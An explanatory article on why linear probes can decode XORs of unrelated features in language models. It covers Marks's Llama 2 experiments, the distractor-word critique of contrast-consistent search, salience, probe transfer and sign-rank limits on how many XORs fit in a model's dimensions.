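# How neural networks represent combinations of features such as XOR

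## Features, linear probes and why XOR is a special case

The exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no properties is true when exactly one of them holds. Language models turn text into long lists of numbers, and simple classifiers can often determine the XOR of two properties from those numbers, even when the properties are unrelated. Researchers have seen this in Meta's Llama 2 with properties as arbitrary as the name a sentence opens with and the presence of the word "not", a combination that has no known use to the model.

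Neural networks may represent combinations of features such as XOR for several reasons. Later stages of the network may need these combinations, in which case training rewards computing them. The combinations may also be a by-product of many features sharing the same neurons. A more speculative explanation is that the network records which features are basic and scales down the rest. Any explanation must also account for the observation that single features seem to change the network's activations much more than their combinations do. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a few concepts and some geometry.

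### Activations, features and directions

A neuron's activation is its output for a given input. The activations of a layer of 5,000 neurons form a vector, or point, in a space of 5,000 dimensions. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep one vector for each token position. Each layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, a term that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The vector at one token can hold information about earlier tokens. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, classifiers identify the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a language model's vector at the closing full stop.

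Here, a feature is a yes-or-no property of the input, such as "the statement contains the word *not*". A basic feature is one that the network treats as a unit, and a derived feature is a function of basic features. Whether a feature is basic depends on the network rather than on our vocabulary. For example, "New York" is two words, but a network may well treat the city as one unit. A combination is any Boolean (true-or-false) function of two or more features, and a conjunction is the special case AND.

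A common working assumption is that a network encodes a feature as a direction, so that the feature's presence shifts the activation vector by a fixed amount in that direction. The usual example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

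The assumption that features are directions does not hold everywhere. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models represent in a circle. They also note that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. In their view, the claim that a feature is a direction is precise only for a specified model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

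A linear probe tests whether a direction in activation space represents a feature. The researcher records the activation vector h for many labelled inputs and fits weights w and an offset c so that the score w · h + c is positive when the feature is present and negative when it is absent. The two cases are then separated by a flat boundary in activation space. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses a linear probe on the residual stream at a given word to predict whether the word is a plural or a past tense, and compares it with a nonlinear classifier to check whether the linear probe misses anything. A feature is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it accurately on inputs that were not used for fitting.

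Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two features stored in a single number. One feature adds 1 to the number and the other subtracts 1. When only one is present, the sign shows which. When both are present they cancel, and the number is 0, as it is when neither is present. If each feature is present independently on 1% of inputs, both are present on one input in 10,000, and a decoder that splits the number by sign recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the features are, so a linear probe's poor performance does not prove that a feature is absent. With thousands of dimensions, the directions can be nearly orthogonal (at right angles) and overlap only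 slightly. The remaining effect of one feature's presence on the reading of another is called interference.

### The four corners of a square

Let a and b be two features, each coded +1 for present and −1 for absent. Suppose the network encodes them along two orthogonal directions with equal strength. Ignoring noise, every input lands on one of the four corners of a square, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. A vertical line separates inputs where a is present from those where it is absent, and a horizontal line does the same for b. For combinations of the two features, we can score each corner by its position along the diagonal, a + b.

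| Corner | a + b | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both present | +2 | true | true | false |
| only a | 0 | false | true | true |
| only b | 0 | false | true | true |
| neither | −2 | false | false | false |

If two features are each coded as +1 when true and −1 when false, a linear probe can score an input by adding them, which gives −2, 0 or 2. A threshold at +1 on this score computes AND, and a threshold at −1 computes OR. No single threshold computes XOR, because XOR is true when the score is 0 and false when it is −2 or 2.

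No other direction works either. Along any direction, the scores of two opposite corners average to the score of the centre of the square. If a probe for XOR worked, the "only a" and "only b" corners would both score above the threshold, so the centre would too. But the "both" and "neither" corners would both score below the threshold, so the centre would also have to score below it, which is a contradiction.

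Of the 16 Boolean functions of two features a and b, this argument excludes only XOR and its negation, which is true when a and b agree. A linear probe can compute the other 14 from the linear representations of a and b. A linear probe for XOR can still classify three of the four combinations of a and b correctly by computing OR instead. If the four combinations are equally common, the baseline accuracy for an XOR probe is therefore 75% rather than 50%.

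AND is automatically linearly separable only because the inputs sit in four tight clusters. Suppose instead that the activations are spread evenly over a square, with one coordinate for a and one for b, each running from 0 to 1, and that a feature counts as present when its coordinate exceeds 0.5. One straight cut still reads a perfectly and another reads b, but no straight cut isolates the quarter of the square where both are present. The point (0.6, 0.6) is in that quarter, but it also lies inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0.49) and (0.49, 1), none of which has both features. Any cut that puts those three corners on one side therefore puts (0.6, 0.6) there too. The best diagonal cut still classifies 11 in 12 inputs correctly, about 92%, so a probe can score well on AND even when AND is not linearly separable.

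### The interaction vector

Real activations need not form a square. Whatever shape the four group means take, one can always write them as

mean(a, b) = m + a p + b q + ab r

Here m is the overall average. The main-effect vectors p and q give the shifts that go with a and with b. The interaction vector r goes with the product ab, which equals −1 exactly when one feature is present without the other, so r is the part of the activations that carries the XOR. Writing the sign of a first and the sign of b second,

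r = (mean(++) − mean(+−) − mean(−+) + mean(−−)) / 4

If a neuron outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, its entry in r is (1 − 0 − 0 + 0)/4 = 1/4. If it outputs the number of features present, the entry is (2 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0. For an OR neuron, the entry is −1/4. Any neuron whose response to a depends on b therefore contributes to r, even if the network does not compute XOR as such.

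Switching a on moves the mean activation by 2(p + r) when b is present and by 2(p − r) when b is absent. A nonzero r only means that the network's encoding of a changes slightly when b is present.

If part of r is perpendicular to the plane of p and q, the four means no longer lie in one plane. Two opposite corners of the square move up and the other two move down, forming a tetrahedron that may be very flat. The output of a probe along that perpendicular part has one sign where XOR is true and the other where it is false. The means are then linearly separable for all 16 Boolean functions of a and b. The distance the corners must move for a probe to work on individual inputs depends on the noise.

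If r instead lies in the plane of p and q, so that r = αp + βq, XOR is linearly decodable only when |α| + |β| exceeds 1. Some other function then stops being decodable, because four points in a plane allow linear decoding of at most 14 of the 16 functions. For example, if r = 1.5p, a acts along p with strength 2.5 when b is present and −0.5 when b is absent. The position along p then gives XOR without error, but a itself is no longer linearly decodable. If r = 0.6p + 0.6q, OR is the function that can no longer be decoded. This suggests a way to check whether r has a part outside the plane of p and q. If linear probes succeed for a, for b, for XOR and for each of the four corners against the rest, the four means cannot all lie in one plane, so r must have such a part.

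### High accuracy with little variance

Suppose a and b are independent and each is present half the time, the vectors p, q and r are orthogonal, and the noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation s in every direction. The length of p is 10s and the length of r is 3s.

A probe for feature a projects onto p, where the two groups are centered at +10s and −10s. It errs only when the noise exceeds ten standard deviations, which in practice never happens. A probe for XOR projects onto r, where the groups are centered at +3s and −3s. Its accuracy is Φ(3), the probability that a standard normal variable is below 3, which is 99.87%. A test set of a few hundred inputs is too small to distinguish the two probes by their accuracy.

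The variances are far apart, though. Along p the activations have variance 100s² from the feature plus s² from the noise, 101s² in all. Along r the total is 9s² + s² = 10s². The amount of variation along a feature's direction is its salience, and by that measure a beats the XOR about ten to one. Keeping p at 10s and changing only r shows how accuracy flattens out while the variance keeps moving:

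| Length of r | Accuracy of a probe along r | Variance along r | Variance along p ÷ variance along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 84.1% | 2s² | about 50 |
| 2s | 97.7% | 5s² | about 20 |
| 3s | 99.87% | 10s² | about 10 |
| 10s | practically 100% | 101s² | 1 |

A large number of dimensions makes the contrast starker. In 5,000 dimensions the noise vector as a whole has a typical length of about 71s, more than twenty times the length of r, and a probe along r is none the worse for it, because only the noise along its own direction enters the score. (Finding that direction from limited data is harder.)

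A probe needs larger weights to read a less salient direction. To produce scores of ±1, a probe along r needs a weight vector of length 1/(3s), compared with 1/(10s) for a probe along p. Training often penalises long weight vectors, so when either direction would fit the labels, the trained probe tends to rely more on the more salient one. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports such a difference in a small trained network where a single feature and an XOR are both linearly decodable. The largest readout weight is 4 for the feature and 40/3 for the XOR.

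Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) run into the same problem in practice in *Beyond Decodability*. In wav2vec2, a speech model, their linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (an average over the classes) and the speech sound with 70.3%. They draw no definite conclusion from this about which of the two matters more to the representation. Instead, they run the probe backwards, predicting the activations from the features, then drop one feature at a time and measure how much more variance goes unexplained. In the worked example, dropping a would leave an extra 100s² unexplained and dropping the product ab only 9s², a difference that the accuracy figures don't show.

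### Three senses of "represented"

When researchers say that a network represents a feature, they may mean that the feature is separable, that a linear readout recovers it with small error, or that the network uses it. Much of the disagreement over XOR comes from researchers using different meanings.

Separability asks only for some flat cut with all the inputs that have the feature on one side and all the others on the other. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call this weak linear representation and propose a stricter standard. Let f be a feature with values 1 and 0, and h(x) the activation vector for input x. The network represents f ε-linearly if there is one read-off vector w (with a constant offset folded in) such that, for every input x,

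|w · h(x) − f(x)| < ε

With a small ε, the reading has to come out close to 0 or close to 1 every time.

On the square, AND is separable, but every linear reading misses its true value by at least 1/4 at some corner. This is because a linear reading must have the same sum across both diagonals, while the true values of AND sum to 1 across one diagonal and to 0 across the other. The best linear reading gives 3/4 where both features are present, 1/4 where only one is, and −1/4 where neither is. For XOR, the smallest possible worst-case error is 1/2, which a constant reading of 1/2 achieves. AND therefore meets the weaker standard, separability, without an interaction vector, but the activations need one if AND is to be read with small error, as they do for XOR.

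The stricter standard matters because a later layer can build on features that meet it. A ReLU neuron passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. If its input is f₁ + f₂ − 1, its output for exact 0-or-1 features is f₁ AND f₂. If the readings of f₁ and f₂ are each off by less than ε, the output is off by less than 2ε. XOR equals f₁ + f₂ − 2(f₁ AND f₂), so a linear reading that combines this one neuron with the two original readings gives the XOR to within 6ε.

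Features that are only separable lack that guarantee. In the example with evenly spread coordinates, inputs with and without feature a can be arbitrarily close together. A layer of ReLU neurons is a continuous function, so it cannot give readings near 0 and near 1 for such close inputs, and no such layer computes AND with small error on every input. Hänni and colleagues claim that no layer of neurons makes AND even separable in such a case, which is too strong. If the coordinates x₁ and x₂ are measured from their thresholds, then ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the smaller of the two, which is positive exactly when both features are present. Three neurons therefore separate AND, but they leave no margin, and without one the next layer can make little use of the result.

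A network uses a feature when changing that feature inside the network changes what the network does next. A probe cannot show this, because the researcher supplies its weights and the network's later layers may contain nothing like them. Showing use requires an intervention, such as removing the feature's direction or adding to it and observing the output. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can alter it. Shi and colleagues rank evidence about features on six levels, with recovery by a specified kind of decoder at level two and causal use at level five. Hänni and colleagues prove that wide enough layers with random weights make conjunctions readable even before training, so a feature could be decodable without the network using it. A by-product XOR is one that a probe can decode although nothing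 in training rewarded computing it.

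## The Llama 2 experiments and the two puzzles they raised

The question of whether language models encode XORs of unrelated features arose more or less by accident. In December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind criticised a method for finding knowledge in language models. Some of their results made sense only if the model encoded an XOR that it had no evident use for. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) set out to show that models don't encode such XORs, but found that Llama 2 does.

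### The distractor words

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and three co-authors tried to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations alone, without labelled examples and without relying on the model's own answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two activation vectors comes from the last word, so the method takes that difference out. It subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector, and divides each group by its standard deviation. A linear probe then gives each text a number p between 0 and 1, and training minimises the sum over all questions of

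(p(Yes) − (1 − p(No)))² + min(p(Yes), p(No))²

The left-hand term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The right-hand term penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for every input. Truth does not appear in the formula, but Burns and colleagues expected few other features to satisfy it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the objective equally well. For example, a probe can output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the sum above is zero. Up to negation, this probe computes the XOR of "mentions an animal" and "ends in Yes". The proof shows that such a probe would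 be optimal, but not whether a linear probe on real activations could be one.

To find out, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews. Each prompt contained a review and ended by calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative". They added the word "Banana" to the prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. They took activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and compared three methods that need no labels, each with 50 random seeds: contrast-consistent search, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

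All three methods recovered the sentiment with high accuracy when there was no extra word. Adding the word reduced their accuracy on sentiment to 50%, which is chance. PCA and clustering instead separated the examples with "banana" from those with "shed", and contrast-consistent search did so with 100% accuracy in many of its runs. The team found similar results on other datasets and on two versions of T5, a smaller model.

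A more realistic distractor had much the same effect. When the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random, the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only detect whether the two sentiment words in the prompt, Alice's and the final one, are the same or different, which would be an XOR of the two words. The result therefore doesn't establish that the methods found a representation of what Alice believes.

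In a subtler version, Alice never states an opinion on the text. Instead, the prompt includes earlier examples in which she names each text's topic correctly, unless the text is about a company, when she deliberately gets it wrong. To predict her answers, a probe has to take the XOR of the correct answer and "is about a company". Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her answers on texts about companies, while PCA and clustering mostly predicted the correct answer.

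The banana result is odder than it looks, because the method should have been blind to the extra word. Let a be the final sentiment word (+1 for "positive") and b the extra word (+1 for "Banana"), so that the mean activation is m + a p + b q + ab r. The average over the "positive" texts is m + p, and over the "negative" texts m − p. Subtracting these averages leaves b(q + r) for a "positive" text and b(q − r) for a "negative" one. The PCA method works on the difference between the two texts of a pair, which is

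b(q + r) − b(q − r) = 2b r

The main-effect vector q of the extra word has cancelled, so only the interaction vector r separates banana from shed. This ignores the division by the standard deviations, which could leave a little of q if they differ between the two groups. Contrast-consistent search also has to rely on r, but for a different reason. A probe that reads q gives both texts of a pair the same number, and the formula penalises that. Chinchilla's activations must therefore have carried the XOR of the sentiment word and a random word at the end of the prompt, strongly enough to outweigh the sentiment of the review.

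### Shah's claim and Marks's objection

Marks, who had worked on how language models represent truth, doubted in an online discussion of the paper that such results were possible. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's co-authors, answered that the normalisation removes the direction of the sentiment word but leaves its XOR with the extra word. He said that language models do encode such XORs linearly, and that he had seen this in PCA plots the team did not include in the paper. He guessed that models do this because separate directions for a, b and their XOR let later layers compute any Boolean function of the two features linearly, which seems useful.

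Shah did not claim that this holds for every pair of features. He wrote that models are messy and that the drawbacks of a third direction may sometimes outweigh its benefits. The XOR might also be especially useful where a statement precedes "Yes" or "No", since that combination determines whether the text as a whole is correct. He guessed that models compute XORs in other contexts too, but called this speculation.

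Even a general tendency of this kind seemed absurd to Marks. He argued that if models encoded the XOR of a with some unrelated b, a probe for a trained only on inputs without b should fail on inputs with b. In his experience, probes usually still work after such changes. He proposed training a probe to tell "true banana" from "false banana", then testing it on "true shed" and "false shed".

Shah expected the probe to pass, because the direction for "true" would be more prominent than the direction for the XOR and the probe would mostly follow it. He expected it to fail if the researcher first removed the direction for "true" by normalisation, as contrast-consistent search does. In the notation above, once p is removed, the part that depends on a is a r when the second word is "banana" and −a r when it is "shed", so a probe trained on one gets the other exactly backwards and scores 0%. Neither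 man had tested these predictions, and Marks decided to run his own experiments.

### What Marks measured

Marks tested the claim that whenever a model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even when there is no reason for it to. By "linearly represents" he means only that the feature is linearly decodable, although he normally reserves the phrase for features the model uses.

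His data were short statements about where cities are. One set contained plain statements, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and the other their negations, with 1,500 statements in each. About half of the statements in either set are true. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the plain statements and in front of the negations of those same statements, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. That gave him three features to track:

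- whether the statement begins with "Alice",
- whether it contains the word "not",
- whether it is true.

"Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" has all three. "Bob: The city of Kaifeng is in Mexico" has none.

Marks ran the statements through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For each statement, he recorded the 5,120-dimensional residual stream vector at layer 14 for the final token, which is always the full stop. He trained linear probes with logistic regression on 80% of the statements and measured their accuracy on the other 20%, about 600 statements.

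Linear probes for the XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case he looked at. He stresses the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", which has no natural meaning and no obvious use in predicting the next word. A probe that computed OR instead would have scored 75%.

He then repeated the analysis after subtracting the mean of the negated statements from each negated statement, and likewise for the plain statements. This imitates the normalisation in contrast-consistent search and removes the main-effect vector of "not", so a linear probe can no longer detect the word. Probes for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", and of "not" and truth, stayed accurate. The interaction vectors remain after the subtraction for the same reason as in the banana experiment.

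Two variants changed the position and content of the features. In one, the name stood at the end of the statement, and Marks took the activations at the name itself. In the other, each input consisted of random text generated by a Llama model, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The probes for XORs were again perfect or nearly perfect. The second variant may be the stronger evidence, because nobody has proposed a use for the XOR of "true" and "banana" after random text. For statements containing "not", Shah replied that combining other features with the presence of "not" could well be useful to a model, since that is how negation works, and Marks agreed that this was a sensible hypothesis.

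PCA gave the first sign that the XORs differ from the features they combine. The presence of "not" lay along the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation, and the presence of "Alice" lay along the third. Their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component onwards, and Marks plotted it on components seven to ten. The XOR accounts for less of the variation than either feature, yet a probe can detect it almost without error. These plots are coarse evidence, because a component's rank shows that it has less variance than those before it, but not how much less.

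Finally, he tested how well a probe for truth carries over from one group of statements to another. A probe trained on statements that begin with "Alice" worked fine on statements that begin with "Bob", but one trained on plain statements did much worse on negated ones, where truth and negation may be linked in a way that truth and "Alice" are not.

### The control with shuffled weights

Perhaps any large network would make XORs decodable. Each layer applies linear maps and simple nonlinear functions to the output of the one before, and with thousands of dimensions, some direction might by chance separate inputs where the XOR is true from those where it is false. To check this, Marks shuffled the weights of Llama 2 along the last dimension of each parameter array, which erases what the model has learned but keeps many statistical properties of its weights. He then trained the same probes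 on the shuffled model's activations.

| Feature | Llama 2 13B | Same model with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| begins with "Alice" | linearly decodable | linearly decodable |
| contains "not" | linearly decodable | linearly decodable |
| XOR of the two | linearly decodable | no better than the 75% that OR gives |
| statement is true | linearly decodable | not linearly decodable |

The individual words remain decodable because the model still assigns the same vector to "Alice" each time the name occurs, even if that vector is now scrambled. Truth can no longer be decoded, as expected, because the model no longer contains any geographical knowledge. This failure also shows that the statements contain no simple cue, such as a country whose name occurs mostly in true statements, that a probe could use instead of that knowledge.

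Marks concluded that the XOR is not there by chance and that training contributes to it. This is fair for the kind of chance he had in mind, where a network's size and nonlinearity alone would produce the XOR. But training may not have rewarded the XOR itself, which could be a side effect of other useful computation that a trained network does and a shuffled one does not. A shuffled network may also not be representative of random networks in general, since Hänni and colleagues prove that wide enough random layers make conjunctions readable.

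### Doubts about the data and attempts on other models

Some of the probes in these experiments scored well below 50%, which worried several readers. A probe that has learned nothing should get about half of the answers right, so a much lower score suggests a fault in the method.

The fault lay in how the data were split. Suppose the dataset contains ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the training set gets all five true ones and three of the false ones, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to associate India with true statements gets both wrong. With 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of the training set, so it will find such patterns. Pairing statements with their negations probably made the problem worse. The negation of a true statement is false, so when one is in the training set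 and the other is in the test set, a probe that relies on the city's name mislabels the one in the test set.

This flaw is unlikely to have produced the main result. A statement and its negation begin with the same name but differ in the word "not", so they have opposite values for the XOR of "Alice" and "not". Recognising the city would therefore have lowered that probe's accuracy, yet it was nearly perfect. The result for the XOR of "not" and truth is less certain, because a statement and its negation have the same value for it, so memorising cities could have raised the probe's accuracy.

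Marks acknowledged the problem and reran the experiment on 10,000 inputs. Each consisted of text generated by a Llama model, then either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". He saw this mostly as a check that the accuracies far below 50% go away with more data. He also noted a weak result for "true", which he attributed to taking the activations one word later, at "banana" or "shed". He added that a proper test would need features that are clearly linearly decodable but do not depend on a single word.

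One commenter came close to such a test and could not reproduce the effect. They put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 randomly sampled Amazon product reviews and probed an unnamed model for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes for each of the two features exceeded 90% accuracy. Accuracy on the XOR varied by layer and reached at most 75%, which a probe for OR can also achieve on XOR. The commenter called the result low-confidence and had not tried the test on Llama 2. Product reviews are longer and more varied than Marks's statements, and another reader suspected that the effect might require short, uniform texts.

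Other researchers looked at Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama 2 13B. They found accuracy above 75% on the XOR only at the last layer, at step 16,000 of training. This suggests that not every transformer represents the XOR from the start, although one observation in one small model is weak evidence.

No replication of the Llama 2 experiments seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, although Marks made his code and datasets public. The direct evidence is strong for one model on short, artificial inputs, but there is little for other models or kinds of input. The banana experiments on Chinchilla and T5 are indirect evidence, since they are hard to explain without an interaction vector. It is still unknown how often two arbitrary features in ordinary text have a decodable XOR.

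### If XORs are decodable, why do probes transfer?

Marks now had a result that he had an argument against. The argument concerns cross-condition transfer. A researcher trains a probe for a on inputs where b is always false and tests it on inputs where b is always true. The premises are these:

- The XOR of a and b is linearly decodable, so the interaction vector r is not zero.
- The XOR is as salient as a itself, so r is as long as p.
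- The noise is the same in every direction, so the trained probe points straight from the mean of one group to the mean of the other.

While b is false, the group means are m − q + a(p − r). The two groups differ along p − r, and this is the direction w that the probe picks up. Once b is true, the means are m + q + a(p + r). The part of the probe's score that depends on a is then

a (p − r) · (p + r) = a (|p|² − |r|²)

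If p and r are equally long, this is zero. Inputs with a and inputs without it receive the same average score, and the accuracy is 50%. The angle between p and r doesn't matter, and neither does q, which shifts every score by the same amount.

A probe cannot distinguish a from a XOR b if b never changes in the training data. When b is always false, for example, a XOR b equals a. Because the two signals are equally good, the probe uses both. In the test data, where b is true, the XOR signal has the opposite sign, so the two cancel.

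The feature b can be anything that separates the test data from the training data. If the training set consists of film reviews and the test set consists of product reviews, b might be "is about a product". If the premises held for every such feature, even a minor change of subject would reduce a probe to chance accuracy. In practice, probes often keep much of their accuracy and lose it gradually as the test data become less similar to the training data. In Marks's own experiment, a probe trained on Alice's statements transferred successfully to Bob's.

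Marks's measurements support the premise that XORs are decodable, at least for this kind of input. The obvious premise to reject is equal salience, and the PCA plots are evidence against it. If p is longer than r, the expression above is positive and the probe can transfer. Marks accepted this explanation but found it unsatisfying because he didn't see why basic features should be more salient.

Even then, part of the problem remains because r still contributes to the probe's direction. If the model did not represent XORs, a feature that never varies in the training data would not harm the probe. When it does represent them, a probe for truth trained only on statements about geography also picks up the XOR of truth and "is about geography". Shah thought this was the familiar problem of spurious correlation, since a and the XOR coincide in the training data. Marks agreed that it could be described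 that way but saw a practical difference, because a researcher can identify a few suspicious features and vary them in the training data but can hardly do so for every feature the model encodes.

### How many XORs can 5,120 dimensions hold?

The other argument relies on the fact that an XOR is itself a yes-or-no feature. If any two linearly decodable features have a linearly decodable XOR, then so do that XOR and a third feature, and so on. Three features a, b and c would therefore give seven decodable features: the original three, the XOR of each pair, and the XOR of all three. In general, N features would give 2^N − 1, one for every non-empty subset. Marks thought most people would be astonished to learn that a model represents exponentially more features than they had assumed.

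Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, so a large number of features is not necessarily a problem. A commenter on the post therefore asked whether some arrangement could make all the XORs of N features separable in a modest number of dimensions. Another commenter answered that none could, because of a theorem about sign rank.

Write down a table with one column for each of the 2^N combinations of feature values and one row for each selection of features, including the empty one. Enter −1 where the XOR of the selected features is true and +1 where it is false. (For more than two features, the XOR is true when an odd number of them are.) For two features this gives

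| | neither | only a | only b | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing selected | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| a | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| b | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| a XOR b | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

This is a Hadamard matrix, a table of signs in which any two rows are orthogonal. Its sign rank is the lowest rank of any real matrix with the same pattern of signs. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) explains that this is also the smallest number of dimensions in which one can place a point for each column and a flat cut through the origin for each row, so that each cut separates the points where its row has a plus from those where it has a minus. In a network, the points are activation vectors and the cuts are linear probes. A probe's offset counts as one extra dimension.

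Forster proved in 2002 that the sign rank of such a table can't be small if its spectral norm is small. In the form that appears in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (2019), the bound is

sign rank ≥ √(rows × columns) / spectral norm

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The rows of the Hadamard matrix are orthogonal and each has length 2^(N/2), so the matrix stretches every vector by a factor of 2^(N/2). The matrix has 2^N rows and 2^N columns, so its sign rank is at least 2^N / 2^(N/2) = 2^(N/2).

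| Features N | XORs, 2^N − 1 | Dimensions needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,024 |
| 24 | 16,777,215 | 4,096 |
| 25 | 33,554,431 | 5,793 |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 33,554,432 |

Llama 2 13B has 5,120 dimensions, or 5,121 with the offset. That is too few for every repeated XOR of 25 features to be decodable if the features can occur in every combination, and a language model surely encodes more than 25 features. The claim that XORs are always decodable is therefore false when applied repeatedly, for Llama 2 and any other model of realistic size.

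Forster's bound applies only if the probes make no mistakes. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026), by Bindua, Hatami and colleagues, shows that if each probe may be wrong on a small fixed fraction of inputs, the same matrix needs at most N^(c√N) dimensions, for some constant c. For large N, this is far below 2^(N/2), but because c is unspecified, it gives no useful figure for 25 features. A model could thus conceivably allow probes for all the XORs to be right 99% of the time in fewer dimensions than Forster's bound requires.

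However, such probes would have to work with very faint signals. If all combinations of features are equally common, the 2^N rows of the table are uncorrelated with one another and together span every function of the features. Linear readings of a vector with d dimensions, plus a constant, span at most d + 1 of these 2^N dimensions. The share of each row that its best linear reading recovers, measured by squared error, therefore adds up to at most d + 1 over all the rows. For 25 features in Llama 2, the average share is at most 5,121 / 33,554,432, or about 0.015%. Nearly all of the XORs fail the stricter standard of Hänni and colleagues, which requires a linear reading to be close to 0 or 1 on every input.

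Marks considered two replies to the counting argument. One is that XORs take up no capacity because they are a by-product, much as AND is separable without the network having to learn it. This reply fails for the full set of XORs, because the bounds concern the number of dimensions in which the points lie, whether or not the XORs are a by-product.

The other reply is that the network encodes XORs of two features but not, or not often, XORs of many. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs, and 5,120 dimensions are enough to give each feature and each pair its own orthogonal direction. This reply is compatible with Marks's reported results, which concern pairs. Shah also thought it more likely. He expected that if XORs arise by accident, the effect would weaken as more features are involved, and that if they arise because they are useful, XORs of many features would rarely be useful enough for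 the network to encode.

Marks was not convinced that usefulness could explain where the network stops computing XORs, because it represented the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which seemed useless. If a network computes XORs indiscriminately, it is unclear why it would compute the XOR of a and b but not the XOR of that result with c, unless something in the network distinguishes the features it started with from the ones it derived.

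## The salience account: basic features vary more than their combinations

On the salience account, the activations do contain XORs, but they vary much less along the direction of an XOR than along the directions of the two features it combines. A probe trained to detect one of those features is therefore mostly unaffected by the XOR, and it keeps working when the other feature changes. Shah was fairly confident that basic features differ in this way from derived ones such as XORs, and Marks's principal-component plots also suggested this.

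Shah sorted the possible causes of this pattern into two groups. In the first, XORs are a by-product of how networks compute in many dimensions. Shah expects the signal to fade in XORs of many features, and the same effect would explain why a single feature has a stronger signal than an XOR of two. In the second, the network computes XORs because later layers can use them, but single features do more to reduce its prediction error. Training often penalises large weights, so the network would put more weight on the features that help most, and those features would produce larger activations. Shah expects both causes to operate to some extent.

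### Salience depends on the data

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, define salience relative to a dataset, so it depends on the inputs as well as on the network. If a feature is present in a share f of the inputs, the variance along its main-effect vector p is

4f(1 − f)|p|² + s²

where s is the standard deviation of the noise. In the earlier example with |p| = 10s and |r| = 3s, each feature was present in half of the inputs. If a is present in only 1% of them, the variance along p falls from 101s² to about 5s², while the variance along r stays at 10s². On such data the XOR is more salient than the basic feature, although p is more than three times as long as r. The account is therefore best read as a claim about the lengths of p and r, or about variances in data where each feature is present half the time, as in Marks's statements.

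A commenter suggested that models form XORs only among their most salient features, perhaps the top fifty. That would keep the number of XORs manageable, since fifty features have 1,225 pairs. Marks doubted that truth ranks so high in ordinary text, although it clearly does in a dataset of simple true and false statements.

### How much salience does transfer need?

Neither Marks nor Shah worked out how much longer p has to be than r for a probe to transfer, but the simplest case can be calculated as follows. As in the argument about equal salience, a probe trained to detect a on data where b is false has the direction w = p − r. Where b is true, the part of its score that depends on a is a(|p|² − |r|²).

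Suppose now that p, q and r are orthogonal and that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s in every direction. The noise in the score then has a standard deviation of s times the length of w, which is s√(|p|² + |r|²). Because q is orthogonal to w, the change in b does not move the scores relative to the probe's threshold. The accuracy on the new inputs is therefore

Φ( (|p|² − |r|²) / (s√(|p|² + |r|²)) )

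The table keeps |r| at 3s and shows what happens to a probe for a as p grows.

| Length of p | Trained where b is false, tested where b is true | Trained on both values of b equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 50% |
| 0.8 × length of r | 20% | 99.2% |
| equal to r | 50% | 99.87% |
| 1.2 × length of r | 80% | 99.98% |
| 1.5 × length of r | 98.1% | above 99.99% |
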